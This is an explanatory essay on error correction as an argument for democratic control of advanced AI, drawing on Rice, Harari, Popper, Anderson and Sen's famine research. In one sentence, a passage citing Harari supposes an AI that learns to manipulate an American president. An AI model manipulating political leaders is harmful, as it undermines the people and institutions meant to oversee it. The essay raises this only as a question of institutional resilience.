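# Error correction and free inquiry as arguments for democratic control of advanced AI

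## What is the error-correction argument for democratic control of AI?

The error-correction argument is that democracies should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they notice and reverse mistakes better than autocracies do. Advanced AI here means the most capable systems, which private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. A democracy, for this purpose, is a state with competitive elections, legal opposition and a press free to criticise the government. An autocracy is a state whose people cannot vote out their rulers and whose rulers can suppress public criticism. The argument's central idea is older than AI. The philosopher Karl Popper defended the "open society" on similar grounds, and the economist Amartya Sen applied related reasoning to famine.

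Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, gave a short version of the argument in November 2025 in Stanford Engineering's podcast episode *The future of emerging technologies*. She said that new technologies will bring mistakes and that "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where congressional hearings and investigative reporting would follow. She said China's government would hide the problem and lie about it, as she says it did with COVID. Rice offered this as one of her reasons for favouring a "light touch" on regulation.

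She had drawn the COVID comparison before, in the February 2025 television interview reported in Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*. She accepted then that regulation would come but asked that it not stop innovation. In 2026, according to the financial news outlet Funds Society, she told an audience of finance executives that nobody will ever predict all the problems AI will create, so its development should happen in an open society with investigative journalism and institutional checks. She again wanted minimal regulation, together with a framework joining developers, infrastructure providers and the federal government to avoid "an AI 9/11". The 2026 version is the best argument of the three because it explains that correction matters when prevention cannot catch problems nobody foresaw.

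### Self-correcting mechanisms

The historian Yuval Noah Harari developed a fuller account in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he described dictatorship and democracy as two ways of moving information. In a dictatorship, all information flows to one centre, where one person decides. In a democracy, much of the information passes between companies, associations and private citizens without reaching the government, and most decisions are made away from the capital. Democracies also keep what he calls "self-correcting mechanisms", which can identify and correct the centre's mistakes.

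His main example is the Soviet economy. Central planners could not process so much information fast enough, they made bad decisions, and no mechanism existed to correct them. This very compressed history combines two separate advantages. Spreading decisions out may produce fewer mistakes, but only the second advantage, being able to replace someone who has decided badly, is error correction.

Harari says elections alone are not enough. In Russia and Venezuela, he says, voters gave power to people who then refused to give it back, and a government that controls the courts and the media can easily manipulate the vote. According to Robinson's book review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari also considers science often self-correcting and religion often not. Science contributes free inquiry, the freedom of scientists, journalists and citizens to investigate, publish and dispute findings.

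Political scientists draw a similar line between elections and the institutions around them. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, calls a country an electoral democracy if its elections are free and fair and parties, media and civil society can operate on reasonably level terms. In a liberal democracy, the legislature and courts also check the executive effectively, and citizens have equal civil liberties under the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with only 7% of the world's people living in liberal democracies. Some of the autocracies hold multi-party elections, but their citizens lack the freedoms of association or expression that would make the vote meaningful (Our World in Data, *The “Regimes of the World” data*).

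This matters for Rice's version because hearings and investigative reporting can weaken while elections carry on. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025. Scores also fell for how far Congress investigates the executive in practice and how far the press criticises government decisions, while the electoral scores stayed stable.

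The scores rest on expert judgement, and small changes can move a country between categories. Our World in Data notes that Zambia once went from autocracy to democracy when its score rose from 0.49 to just over 0.5. The scores also measure scrutiny of the government, and a Congress that does little to scrutinise a president may still question an AI company closely. The American decline is therefore evidence against Rice's premise, but it isn't conclusive.

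Harari reports a prominent hypothesis that AI will favour dictatorships, because a central AI could process the vast amounts of data that overwhelmed human planners. He replies that the AI would still be "very, very fallible" and that a dictatorship would have no means of correcting it. He adds that AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it can start making decisions itself, whereas a printing press prints what its owner chooses. Engineers use the term AI agent more narrowly, for a system that pursues a goal over many steps, running programs or using websites with little human direction. Such a system may have already acted on a mistake by the time anyone reads about it.

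*AI is not all good news for dictators*, Spotmedia's interview with Harari, makes the related claim that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. This claim is about resisting a seizure of power, which many separate centres of power could do even if none of them were very good at finding errors.

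### Fallibilism and the premises

Rice and Harari both rely on fallibilism, the view that any belief or policy may be wrong, so that ways of finding and fixing errors matter more than claims to certainty. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson built a theory of democracy on this view in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006). In *Epistemología de la Democracia* (2022), the Spanish translation of that paper, Anderson argues that democracies must recognise that their decisions may be wrong and therefore set up feedback, with periodic elections as a key mechanism. One of her examples is Medicare Part D, the American prescription cover programme for older people. Most people thought the elderly went without medicines because they lacked money. Few foresaw that many subsidised private plans, each with its own rules and forms, would confuse the people the programme was meant to help.

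Anderson contrasts this with a more famous defence of democracy, the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters decide independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. But Anderson points out that an almost infallible majority would have no reason to revisit its decision. The theorem models the vote and leaves out everything afterwards. The error-correction argument doesn't require voters to choose well the first time, as long as the people who bear the consequences can find out what went wrong and protest.

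Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever builds and uses advanced AI will make serious mistakes, and nobody can foresee all of them.
2. The harm a mistake does depends largely on how soon people find it and reverse it.
3. Democracies find and reverse mistakes better than autocracies, because critics can expose a failure and voters can remove those who persist in it.
4. This advantage extends to mistakes with advanced AI.
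5. Therefore, other things being equal, democracies should lead or control advanced AI.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is true of many mistakes but not all, since some do most of their harm at once. The third compares tendencies, so a single cover-up in a democracy or prompt admission by an autocracy does not refute it. The fourth is easy to overlook. The evidence for democratic correction comes mostly from famines, accidents and public policy, where governments were usually responsible and the harm took months or years to build up. With AI, the responsible party may not be a government, and the harm may build up faster.

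### Two conclusions

"Lead or control" covers two different claims. One is that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI. The other is that, within a democracy, AI companies should be accountable to legislatures, courts, regulators and the public, and so should the government for its own use of AI. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

Rice clearly wants democracies to be ahead, but her case for oversight at home is weaker. According to Stanford Engineering's transcript, she said later in the same podcast that she was "okay with" the largest computing companies taking the lead if they wished, and she called the people who run them good citizens. The hearings and reporting she describes come after a mistake has been made, and she says less about rules that would apply beforehand.

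Each claim also needs support that the five lines above do not supply. Staying ahead helps only if being in the lead determines where the dangerous mistakes happen. Even if America leads, a Chinese developer could make the same mistake in secret a year later, and American developers could make more mistakes by rushing to stay ahead. Oversight at home helps only if public institutions can see what the companies are doing and can compel them to stop. The two aims may also conflict, since a rule that makes a company easier to inspect may slow it down. Whether Rice's light touch follows from her premises depends on whether the added oversight is worth the lost speed.

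### An argument from results

The error-correction argument is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls an instrumental justification, because it judges a way of making decisions by its outcomes. Sen's claim about famine is also instrumental. Other justifications don't depend on outcomes. On a liberty-based view, people have a right to share control of the social environment that shapes their lives, including, within limits, the right to decide badly. On an equality-based view, an equal say is the fair way to settle disagreement among people who must live under the same laws. John Locke derived majority rule from the consent people give when they form a political society.

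The error-correction argument is instrumental, so its defenders would have to concede that it favoured autocracy if an autocracy caught and repaired AI failures faster. Someone who believes that people have a right to a say over technology that will change their lives could keep that belief regardless. Instrumental arguments have often been made against democracy, too. Plato thought democracy undermined the expertise that good government needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites modern evidence that many citizens know little about politics and reason towards conclusions that suit their political identity. Error correction can still work when many citizens are ignorant, because a few informed critics may be enough to raise the alarm. Partisan reasoning is a greater threat, because it can lead people to dismiss a true alarm when the other side raises it.

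### The five steps of correction

To undo a mistake, someone must notice it, someone must disclose it, others must criticise it, people with authority must act, and their action must reverse it. In a hypothetical case, a hospital network uses an AI system to rank emergency patients, and the system regularly ranks one group too low.

A nurse or an auditor notices the pattern. They or the hospital disclose it to people outside the hospital. Outside researchers and reporters then test the vendor's explanation, which may be that these patients were less ill. A regulator or the hospital's board orders the system out of use. Finally, staff remove it everywhere and recall the patients it misjudged, which is impossible for those who have already died.

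In this case, correction can fail at any step. The nurse may sign a confidentiality agreement, or the regulator may read the findings and do nothing. A free press helps greatly with disclosure and criticism, but it cannot order a system switched off.

Simple arithmetic shows how much one bad step costs. The figures are illustrative, and they assume that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at another. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is then the product of the five separate chances:

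P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one step falls to 10% and the other four stay at 90%, the total drops to under 7% (0.9⁴ × 0.1). Making the other four perfect would raise the total only to 10%, while raising the weak step to 20% would double it to about 13%.

In practice, the steps are not independent. A scandal that reaches the front page is more likely to draw both criticism and action, while a government that jails reporters damages several steps at once. In the first case, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time could therefore all succeed anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, depending on how their failures overlap. The lopsided case is still limited by its weakest step, because a sequence can never succeed more often than its least reliable step. A country with excellent newspapers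 and a paralysed legislature may therefore correct fewer errors than we would expect from its newspapers alone.

For this reason, people who disagree about the argument usually disagree about particular steps. Secrecy inside an AI company can stop people from noticing or disclosing a fault. A legislature can know about a fault and fail to act on it. Permanent harm can't be reversed, even if every other step succeeds.

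The calculation also covers only one attempt at correction, but societies often get several. A fault that inspectors miss this year may be discovered next year. With a 59% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 83%. The number of possible attempts depends on the correction window, which is the time between the start of a mistake and the point after which nobody can undo it without unacceptable expense or harm. Elections held every four years give voters several chances to correct a bad pension law, but perhaps none to correct an AI system that does its damage in a week.

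## Why did Popper think open societies correct their mistakes?

Karl Popper defended democracy because it gives people repeated chances to undo bad decisions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that only democracy permits "reform without violence, and so the use of reason in political matters". He used "open society" to mean one whose institutions let people criticise and replace policies and rulers peacefully. He wrote the book and a shorter work, *The Poverty of Historicism*, while teaching in New Zealand, after democracy had collapsed in his native Austria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he called the two his "war effort".

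Both books attack historicism, Popper's name for the belief that history follows laws that reveal where society is heading. Someone who thinks they already know the future has little reason to ask whether a policy is working. Popper thought nobody could know it, because what people do depends partly on what they know, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later.

### Getting rid of bad rulers

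Popper complained that Plato had fixed political philosophy on the question "Who should rule?" Plato's answer was the wisest, Marx's was the industrial workers, and others have answered "the people". Cornelissen (2014) explains in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that, for Popper, asking this question encourages the idea that the right ruler needs no check. But rulers are often neither good nor wise, and a free people may even choose a tyrant. Popper therefore asked instead how a country can arrange its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

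Popper's definition of democracy follows from that question. He defines democracies as "governments of which we can get rid without bloodshed", for example through general elections. His definition also requires traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy the institutions that could remove them. A tyranny is a government that its people can remove only through a successful revolution, so in most cases they cannot remove it. The definition of democracy does not include a legal opposition or a free press, but voters could hardly dismiss a government regularly if nobody were free to criticise it.

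Popper did not expect the majority to be right. He called the idea that the people's voice is the voice of God a "classical myth", and he opened his book with a remark by the Athenian statesman Pericles that few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge one. Citizens only have to notice that their health service is failing them, which is easier than designing one, though they may still blame the wrong people for the failure.

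### Small changes and large ones

A new government also needs a way to find out what works. Popper proposed "piecemeal social engineering", changing one institution at a time to reduce a recognised evil, such as poverty or disease, and then adjusting it in light of the results. His examples, quoted in Alexander's *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024), include plans for health insurance, unemployment insurance and educational reform. He contrasted this piecemeal approach with "utopian social engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society according to a blueprint.

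Small changes are easier to learn from because it is easier to tell what effects they had. Suppose a government changes the rules for unemployment benefit in a few districts and leaves everything else alone. If more people then find work there than in similar districts, the new rules are the likely reason. Suppose instead that it introduces ten reforms everywhere on the same day, and unemployment rises. There are now ten possible causes and no unreformed district for comparison, and two reforms that are harmless separately may do damage together. Even an honest government with excellent statisticians would struggle to tell which reform to repeal.

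Popper also thought that large plans lead planners to silence the people who could tell them what was going wrong. Rebuilding a society hurts many people for a long time, and planners who gave way to every complaint would never finish, so they need enough power to override complaints. They also need agreement about the ideal society. Popper held that no rational method can produce that agreement, so disputes about the ideal are settled by force.

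Planners also lack knowledge. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 860* (2014), Popper says that it is easy to centralise power but impossible to centralise the knowledge "distributed over many individual minds". The planner therefore tries to simplify the problem by making people more alike, using education and propaganda to control their interests and beliefs. This stifles criticism, which deprives the planner of needed information. When unexpected effects appear, the planner has to improvise, which Popper mocked as "unplanned planning". Planners who believe that history is moving towards their utopia can also treat the suffering they cause as a necessary stage on the way.

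Alexander writes that Soviet officials judged the success of the plan by how much raw material factories used, so workers made sofas bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might fall from the ceiling. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev criticised this in 1957 and proposed attaching prices to goods, but central planners were to set the prices. Even with criticism from the top, correcting the error still depended on officials who lacked the knowledge to do it. The forced collectivisation of farming had far worse results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes some 10 million deaths to it, partly from mass starvation and partly from the killing of peasants who would not comply.

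These cases fit Popper's account well, but they can't show that size alone was to blame. The Soviet Union had both a vast plan and a one-party state from early on, so we can't tell from its history how the same plan would have gone under a government that voters could remove.

### Why other people must do the checking

Popper took his model of learning from science, in which researchers propose a theory, test it and discard it if it fails. He thought this worked because scientists check one another's work, not because they are unusually fair-minded. In the second volume of *The Open Society* he imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes careful papers based on observation and experiment. Popper concluded that Crusoe's work would lack something essential to scientific method, even if he was honest and brilliant, because nobody else could check his results or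 correct prejudices he did not know he had.

On this view, objectivity comes from scientists checking each other's work. They publish it in a form that others can test, and their rivals have reason to look for faults. Even a vain or partisan scientist can contribute to objective knowledge, as long as opponents can repeat the experiment. Popper applied the same idea to argument in general, and Cornelissen uses Popper's phrase for this, an "inter-personal theory of reason". It starts from the admission that "I may be wrong and you may be right", which makes every other person a possible source of correction.

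Like Crusoe, a ministry that reviews its own work in private has no one else to check it, however sincere its staff are. Appointing less biased reviewers would help a little, but letting hostile outsiders see the evidence would help more.

The comparison with science is weaker when the critics are ordinary citizens, who lack the years of training that physicists share when they check each other's work. The philosopher Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, points out that citizens may be unable to understand the best available theories or judge how the specialist debate about them is going. He suggests giving such theories some institutional protection, especially now that social media are so important, while accepting that the theories may be wrong. This protection would shield sound theories from ignorant attack, but it would also slow the correction of mistaken ones.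 In technical matters, Popper's public criticism depends heavily on the few people who can follow the subject and are free to speak.

### Tocqueville, Mill, Dewey and Anderson

The idea that democracy's strength is its ability to repair mistakes is about a century older than Popper's book. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, had a low opinion of democratic lawmaking and thought aristocracies more skilful at it. But he wrote in *Democracy in America* that the Americans' great advantage was that they could "commit faults which they may afterward repair". *Repairable Mistakes*, a Knowledge Problem essay on this part of the book, gives practical examples: legislatures can repeal bad laws, voters can remove poor officials, and a failed local experiment need not become a national one.

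Later admirers of the remark often leave out Tocqueville's condition that the community must be able to survive its bad laws while it waits for better ones. He thought the United States met that condition. His argument therefore allows democracies to make more mistakes than other states, provided none is ruinous.

John Stuart Mill moved the emphasis from laws to opinions. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people can correct their errors through discussion as well as experience, because they need discussion to interpret experience. If crime rises after a change in sentencing, for instance, the figures alone will not show whether the sentences, the economy or the police caused it. People have to debate the cause, and a government that forbids that debate can make much less use of the figures.

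The American philosopher John Dewey, writing in the first half of the twentieth century, treated democracy as shared inquiry, in which citizens pool what they know about common problems, try a policy and judge it by its consequences. He thought that a policy succeeds if people remain satisfied with its practical results after reflecting on them, and that there is no fixed standard of correct policy for voters to discover.

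In *The Epistemology of Democracy*, Elizabeth Anderson builds on Dewey's model to explain how elections provide feedback. She prefers that model to Condorcet's theorem and to a mathematical result that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the ablest individuals. A free press and public protest provide more feedback between elections. Her case study is of community forestry groups in South Asia that kept women from participating fully. Women gathered much of the firewood and fodder, so the groups silenced people who knew how villagers used the forest, and they managed it worse as a result. Elections alone would not have solved this problem, because the people affected by a rule also have to be able to speak and be heard.

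Some philosophers object to this way of defending democracy. According to Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, the critics include followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who want to keep politics separate from claims to truth, and egalitarians who value fair procedure for its own sake. Their objection matters here because people can disagree about what counts as a mistake. If a reform makes a country richer but less equal, one party will call it a success and the other a failure.

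Popper held that no fact can prove that a goal is right, so a test can show that a policy missed its goal but not that the goal was bad. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that Popper therefore needed a broader idea of reason than his scientific one. Popper's practical answer was that public policy should start with relieving suffering, because people agree about suffering more easily than about the ideal society. That answer is persuasive for famine or unsafe drinking water, but it helps less when a policy relieves one group's suffering while harming another.

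### What a vote leaves unexplained

Dismissing a government belongs mainly to the fourth of the five steps of correction, in which people with authority act. It does little to identify the error, because a voter gives one verdict on hundreds of policies and may base it on a recession that the government did not cause. An election can therefore end a good policy along with the government, while a bad policy that both main parties support survives whichever party wins.

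Popper's partial answer was to favour two-party systems over proportional representation, because voters can tell which party to blame when only one has been in power, and defeat then forces that party to examine its mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in the United States, one of Popper's model countries, one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so voters there often cannot assign blame either. Even a voter who correctly blames the government for rising hospital deaths may not know which decision caused them.

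A better defence is that dismissal limits how long a bad ruler can stay in power and brings in people who lose less by admitting that the old policy failed. It was never meant to show why the policy failed, which journalists, researchers and public inquiries have to find out. Popper's democracy then depends on far more than the vote. A country that kept its elections but intimidated its critics could still change governments peacefully, but each new government would know little about what the last one had got wrong.

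### When problems come tangled together

Alexander argues that Popper's preference for small changes rests on a false choice between fixing problems one by one and rebuilding society completely. Some problems are so closely connected that solving one changes the others, and a sensible reformer would tackle them together.

Alexander explains this with the "fitness landscape", a picture borrowed from evolutionary biology. Each point on a map stands for a combination of policies, and the height of the ground shows how well society does under that combination. A piecemeal reformer always steps uphill and so ends on top of a nearby hill, which may be much lower than the highest mountain. To reach the mountain, society may have to change several policies together and cross a valley, accepting that things will get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States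 and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War, which were both very large and did not lead to dictatorship.

Another equally serious weakness of Popper's method is that small trials can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Suppose a training course helps a few hundred jobseekers win jobs that other applicants would otherwise have filled. The trial looks like a success, but a national version might not raise employment at all.

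Popper could reply that he never set a maximum size for a piecemeal reform. Cornelissen notes that Popper conceded this in *The Poverty of Historicism*. The piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far to go, whereas the utopian has decided in advance that complete reconstruction is necessary. The New Deal and Attlee's programme look piecemeal by that standard, because opponents could reverse parts of them. The US Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, one of Roosevelt's central laws, in 1935, and much of the New Deal carried on without it. British voters removed Attlee in 1951, and the next government returned most of the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service.

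A reader of the map can see the mountain beyond the valley, but a government crossing the valley cannot. While conditions are getting worse, a temporary loss on the way to something better looks much like an ordinary mistake. Ministers will be tempted to tell critics to wait, as Popper feared utopian planners would. Large coordinated reform therefore needs strong critics and a way to reverse it, even when Alexander is right that small steps would not be enough.

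The concession about size, however, leaves only the reformer's attitude to separate piecemeal from utopian reform, and outsiders cannot easily observe that attitude. Popper himself misjudged it when he wrote his two books, regarding at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He became an outspoken opponent of Soviet communism only later. A more reliable test is whether people can find out what a change did and whether they can undo it.

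Neither question mentions elections, and an autocracy may adopt Popper's method without his politics. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* describes a 1987 conference in Wuhan at which three Chinese scholars praised their country's leaders for abandoning utopian engineering in favour of piecemeal engineering, but did not mention Popper's idea of the closed society. Popper would have answered that officials who can punish critics will eventually stop hearing about failed experiments. His argument makes that likely, but it is a prediction about officials' behaviour that only the record of actual autocracies can test.

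### Is the release of an AI system a piecemeal change?

Popper's method is awkward for people who want democracies to develop AI quickly. Like Condoleezza Rice, he assumed that nobody can foresee every problem. Rice favours minimal regulation, but Popper concluded that changes should be small enough to learn from.

Suppose a company releases a new model to a billion people. Within weeks, students are using it to write essays, employers to sort job applications and patients to ask about their symptoms. If reading scores fall the following year, researchers will have to separate the model's effect from the effects of phones, school budgets and every rival AI product. They will find few pupils who have never used an AI product, and those few will probably differ from the rest in other ways. By then, schools and firms will have reorganised their work around the model, which makes it hard to withdraw.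 Learning from such a release is much more like learning from ten simultaneous reforms than from a new benefit rule in a few districts.

It still differs considerably from utopian engineering as Popper described it. No central authority has drawn up a blueprint, rival companies offer different products, and users can complain or leave. Each model may differ only modestly from the one before. A company can also give a new version to 1% of its users and compare them with the rest. With a billion users, that trial covers 10 million people, which is a small proportion but a large number, though the company can stop it within hours if something goes wrong.

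Trials of this kind are good at catching faults that affect the person using the system, such as dangerous medical advice, but much worse at catching harm that spreads to other people. If applicants flood employers with AI-written letters, letters from applicants who wrote their own may go unread too. Comparing users with non-users would then miss much of the damage, because both groups have suffered it. The training-course example has the same problem, but far more people are involved here. Many of the effects of AI that worry people, on jobs, schools and public debate, also spread beyond its users.

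Popper's test therefore counts against fast and very wide deployment, even in a democracy. He objected to large experiments partly because it is hard to work out which of many simultaneous changes caused a result, and an elected government has no special ability to do so. Democracy still helps, because people who are harmed can protest and the government cannot easily silence them. But a government can learn from protest that something is wrong more reliably than it can learn what to change. A piecemeal approach would start with a few hospitals or one school district, keep a comparison group, publish the results and expand if they were good. To detect effects that spread between people, the trial would have to cover a whole town or labour market, because a random sample of users would miss them.

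Delay also harms people. If an AI system detects cancers that doctors miss, patients outside the trial will go without it, and Popper's concern for suffering applies to them as well. That is a good reason to run the trial quickly and to widen it as soon as the benefit is clear. It does not let the developer excuse present harm by pointing to the abundance that some future AI will bring. Popper explicitly rejected that argument, writing that the misery of one generation must not serve as "a mere means" to the lasting happiness of later ones.

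The test also distinguishes two kinds of release that can look alike at first. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can copy, it can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

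## Do free elections and a free press prevent famines?

Famine is the best-known test of the idea that criticism saves governments from their mistakes. Amartya Sen wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

The qualifiers narrow this claim considerably. "Substantial" allows for smaller famines. "Independent" excludes Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943, where people starved under British rule and had little or no power to vote out those responsible. The free-press condition excludes countries that hold elections but silence their reporters.

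Sen thought famines were easy to prevent because the victims are mostly poor people who can no longer afford food, often while other parts of the country have enough. A government can therefore save them by paying them to work on public projects. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, were poor but got through severe droughts without a famine. *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel, 2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives a rough estimate that the poorest tenth of a population may consume as little as 3% of national income, so making up what they lose in a crisis might cost about 1.5%. If a famine goes on for months, it is therefore usually because the government did not know, did not care enough or was unable to act.

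### Incentive and information

Sen's explanation has two mechanisms, incentives and information. Rulers who face elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers expect to suffer politically if they let people starve. Reporters and opposition politicians also bring news of hunger from remote districts to the capital. In the five steps of correction, information helps people notice and disclose the problem, and incentives make the authorities act.

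A dictator with honest officials may know exactly who is starving and do nothing. He and his friends may even profit from knowing early that a shortage is coming, by buying grain before the price rises. A dictator who does care may never find out, because his officials are afraid to tell him. Daniel says this happened repeatedly in Malawi, where the leaders of a women's movement prevented at least one famine by telling the truth when nobody else felt able to.

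Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) argues in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* that Nigeria's relatively free press helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north in 1973–74, although the country lacked free elections and its politics were far from pluralistic. A free press may therefore do some good under an autocrat who tolerates it.

### The Great Leap Forward

Sen's main example is the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly and reorganise its farms into large communes. Sen puts the deaths at nearly 30 million, which would make it the largest famine on record. He had given a range of 23 to 30 million in an earlier lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), and other estimates start at 16.5 million. The government left its policies uncorrected for three years while they killed millions of people a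 year. Sen attributes this to China's lack of opposition parties in parliament, a free press and multiparty elections.

The first failure was that local officials, under pressure to show that the communes were succeeding, reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state then took its share of grain based on these reports, leaving villagers with too little to eat. The false figures also led the central government to believe it had grain to spare.

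Ignorance does not explain all three years, however. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign to Mao, who dismissed him, and the dismissal taught other senior figures to keep quiet. Myhrvold-Hanssen therefore goes too far in writing that China's political elite was unaware of the famine. Mao later said that, without democracy, the leadership would have to rely on "one-sided and incorrect material". He used "democracy" to mean that leaders should listen to opinion from below, and did not propose letting anyone vote them out.

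Sen contrasts China with India, which had famines until the end of British rule and none on a comparable scale afterwards. Error correction explains only part of this difference. Indian governments never tried anything like the Great Leap Forward, so part of India's advantage came from avoiding that mistake rather than correcting it. Independence also changed much in India besides its elections and newspapers.

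### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Comparing Indian states avoids some of these problems. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess studied 16 states from 1958 to 1992. They tested whether, after a bad harvest or a flood, state governments increased food distribution and disaster relief spending by more where more people bought newspapers. Their method controlled for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

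In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the same fall was associated with a 2.28% rise. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for this pattern, while English and Hindi papers made no detectable difference. This makes sense, because regional papers were more likely to report local hunger and to reach the people who depended on the state government for help.

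Besley and Burgess explain the result with a model of voters who cannot directly see how hard their government is working. Suppose a disaster hits a share β of the vulnerable voters. Each of them has a chance p of learning that the government helped, and each of the others has a smaller chance q. The share of vulnerable voters who know about the help is then:

s = βp + (1 − β)q

People hit by the disaster may learn about relief by receiving it, but others have to read about it. More newspapers raise both p and q, so a politician wins more votes for the same effort. Those extra votes matter only if the election is close enough. In the model, a self-interested politician who is certain to win or lose makes no effort. The Indian data also fit this prediction, since governments responded more strongly where turnout was higher and the parties were more evenly matched.

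Newspaper circulation could be a sign of something else, such as better schooling. To reduce this problem, the study used only the differences in circulation predicted by who owned the newspapers, and the link remained. But it measured relief rather than deaths. Every state in the data also had elections and a fairly free press, so the study shows that more newspapers improve a democracy's response, not that a democracy outperforms a dictatorship.

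### Counting famine deaths across countries

Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, made that wider comparison across 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. They began from a weakness in Sen's account of incentives. People outside the famine area pay for relief through higher taxes or food prices, so if the starving are few, an elected government may lose more votes by helping them than by ignoring them. An autocrat faces a similar choice but can limit the expense by protecting only the affected members of the elite and leaving everyone else to starve. They therefore expected some famine deaths in democracies, but fewer than in autocracies.

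Their data contain 35 deadly famines, nine of them in democracies. Slightly under a third of the countries were democratic, so deadly famines were not much rarer there. They were smaller on average, with about 43,000 deaths against 82,000 in autocracies. But those averages depend heavily on two famines, in Bangladesh in 1974 (1.5 million deaths) and in Sudan in 1988 (250,000). Without them, the averages drop to about 17,000 in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies. The sample also omits North Korea's famine of the 1990s because of missing data. Including it would have raised the average for autocracies, since estimates of its death toll run from 600,000 to 3.5 million.

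The statistical analysis is more informative than the raw averages because it controls for income, civil war, population and the share of people affected. On a seven-point scale of political rights, each extra point more than halved the expected number of deaths. A different measure of democracy gave a similar result, although it narrowly missed statistical significance in a simpler version of the model. When many people were affected, foreign food aid saved lives in both autocracies and democracies, but the estimated effect was about four times as large in democracies. Plümper and Neumayer suggest that autocrats divert more of the aid to their supporters.

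The same relationship between political rights and famine deaths holds for 102 low- and middle-income countries between 1972 and 2006. Democracies with less corruption and more effective administrations also have fewer famine deaths than other democracies, and the same is true among autocracies, though there is much less data on this. The evidence is weaker on whether democracies have fewer famines, as opposed to fewer deaths.

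The famine specialist Alex de Waal looked at a longer period in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*. He compared famines with V-Dem's freedom of expression score, which runs from 0 to 1. Most large famines happened under heavy censorship. In his comparison of seven countries, the only famine that killed 100,000 people or more where the score was 0.5 or higher was Sudan's in 1988.

Wealth may explain part of this pattern. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* reports that every famine caused by natural calamity since 1870 struck a country with an annual income per person below $1,100, in 2011 dollars. Rich countries are more often democracies, and they would rarely have famines under any government. The most useful comparisons are therefore between poor countries. Between 1979 and 1984, food production fell by 38% in Zimbabwe and 17% in Botswana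 without a famine in either country, while Sudan and Ethiopia had famines though their production fell by only 11% and 12%. This is good evidence that governments matter more than harvests, but weaker evidence about democracy, because Ethiopia was fighting civil wars throughout those years and Sudan's civil war resumed in 1983.

The advantage extends beyond famine. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviews research on disasters in general and concludes that democracy and good government reduce a country's vulnerability, while corruption increases it. Its own analysis finds that countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing harm from extreme events. A free press can warn that a river is about to flood, but responding to the warning also takes resources such as boats.

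### Famines under elected governments

The exceptions to Sen's rule are useful because they show which mechanism failed. The most disputed is the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze listed Bihar among the threatened famines that public action had averted. Writing alone, Drèze was more cautious and found "precious little evidence" for the claim that nobody had starved.

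Registered deaths in Bihar were above normal by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967. In a population of roughly 50 million, that is 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths. Plümper and Neumayer give these figures as the two ends of a range, though they are for different years, so the total would be about 225,000 if both were right. But the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought the registers too poor either to establish a large excess or to rule one out. They did find that infant deaths had risen more in the districts the drought hit hardest.

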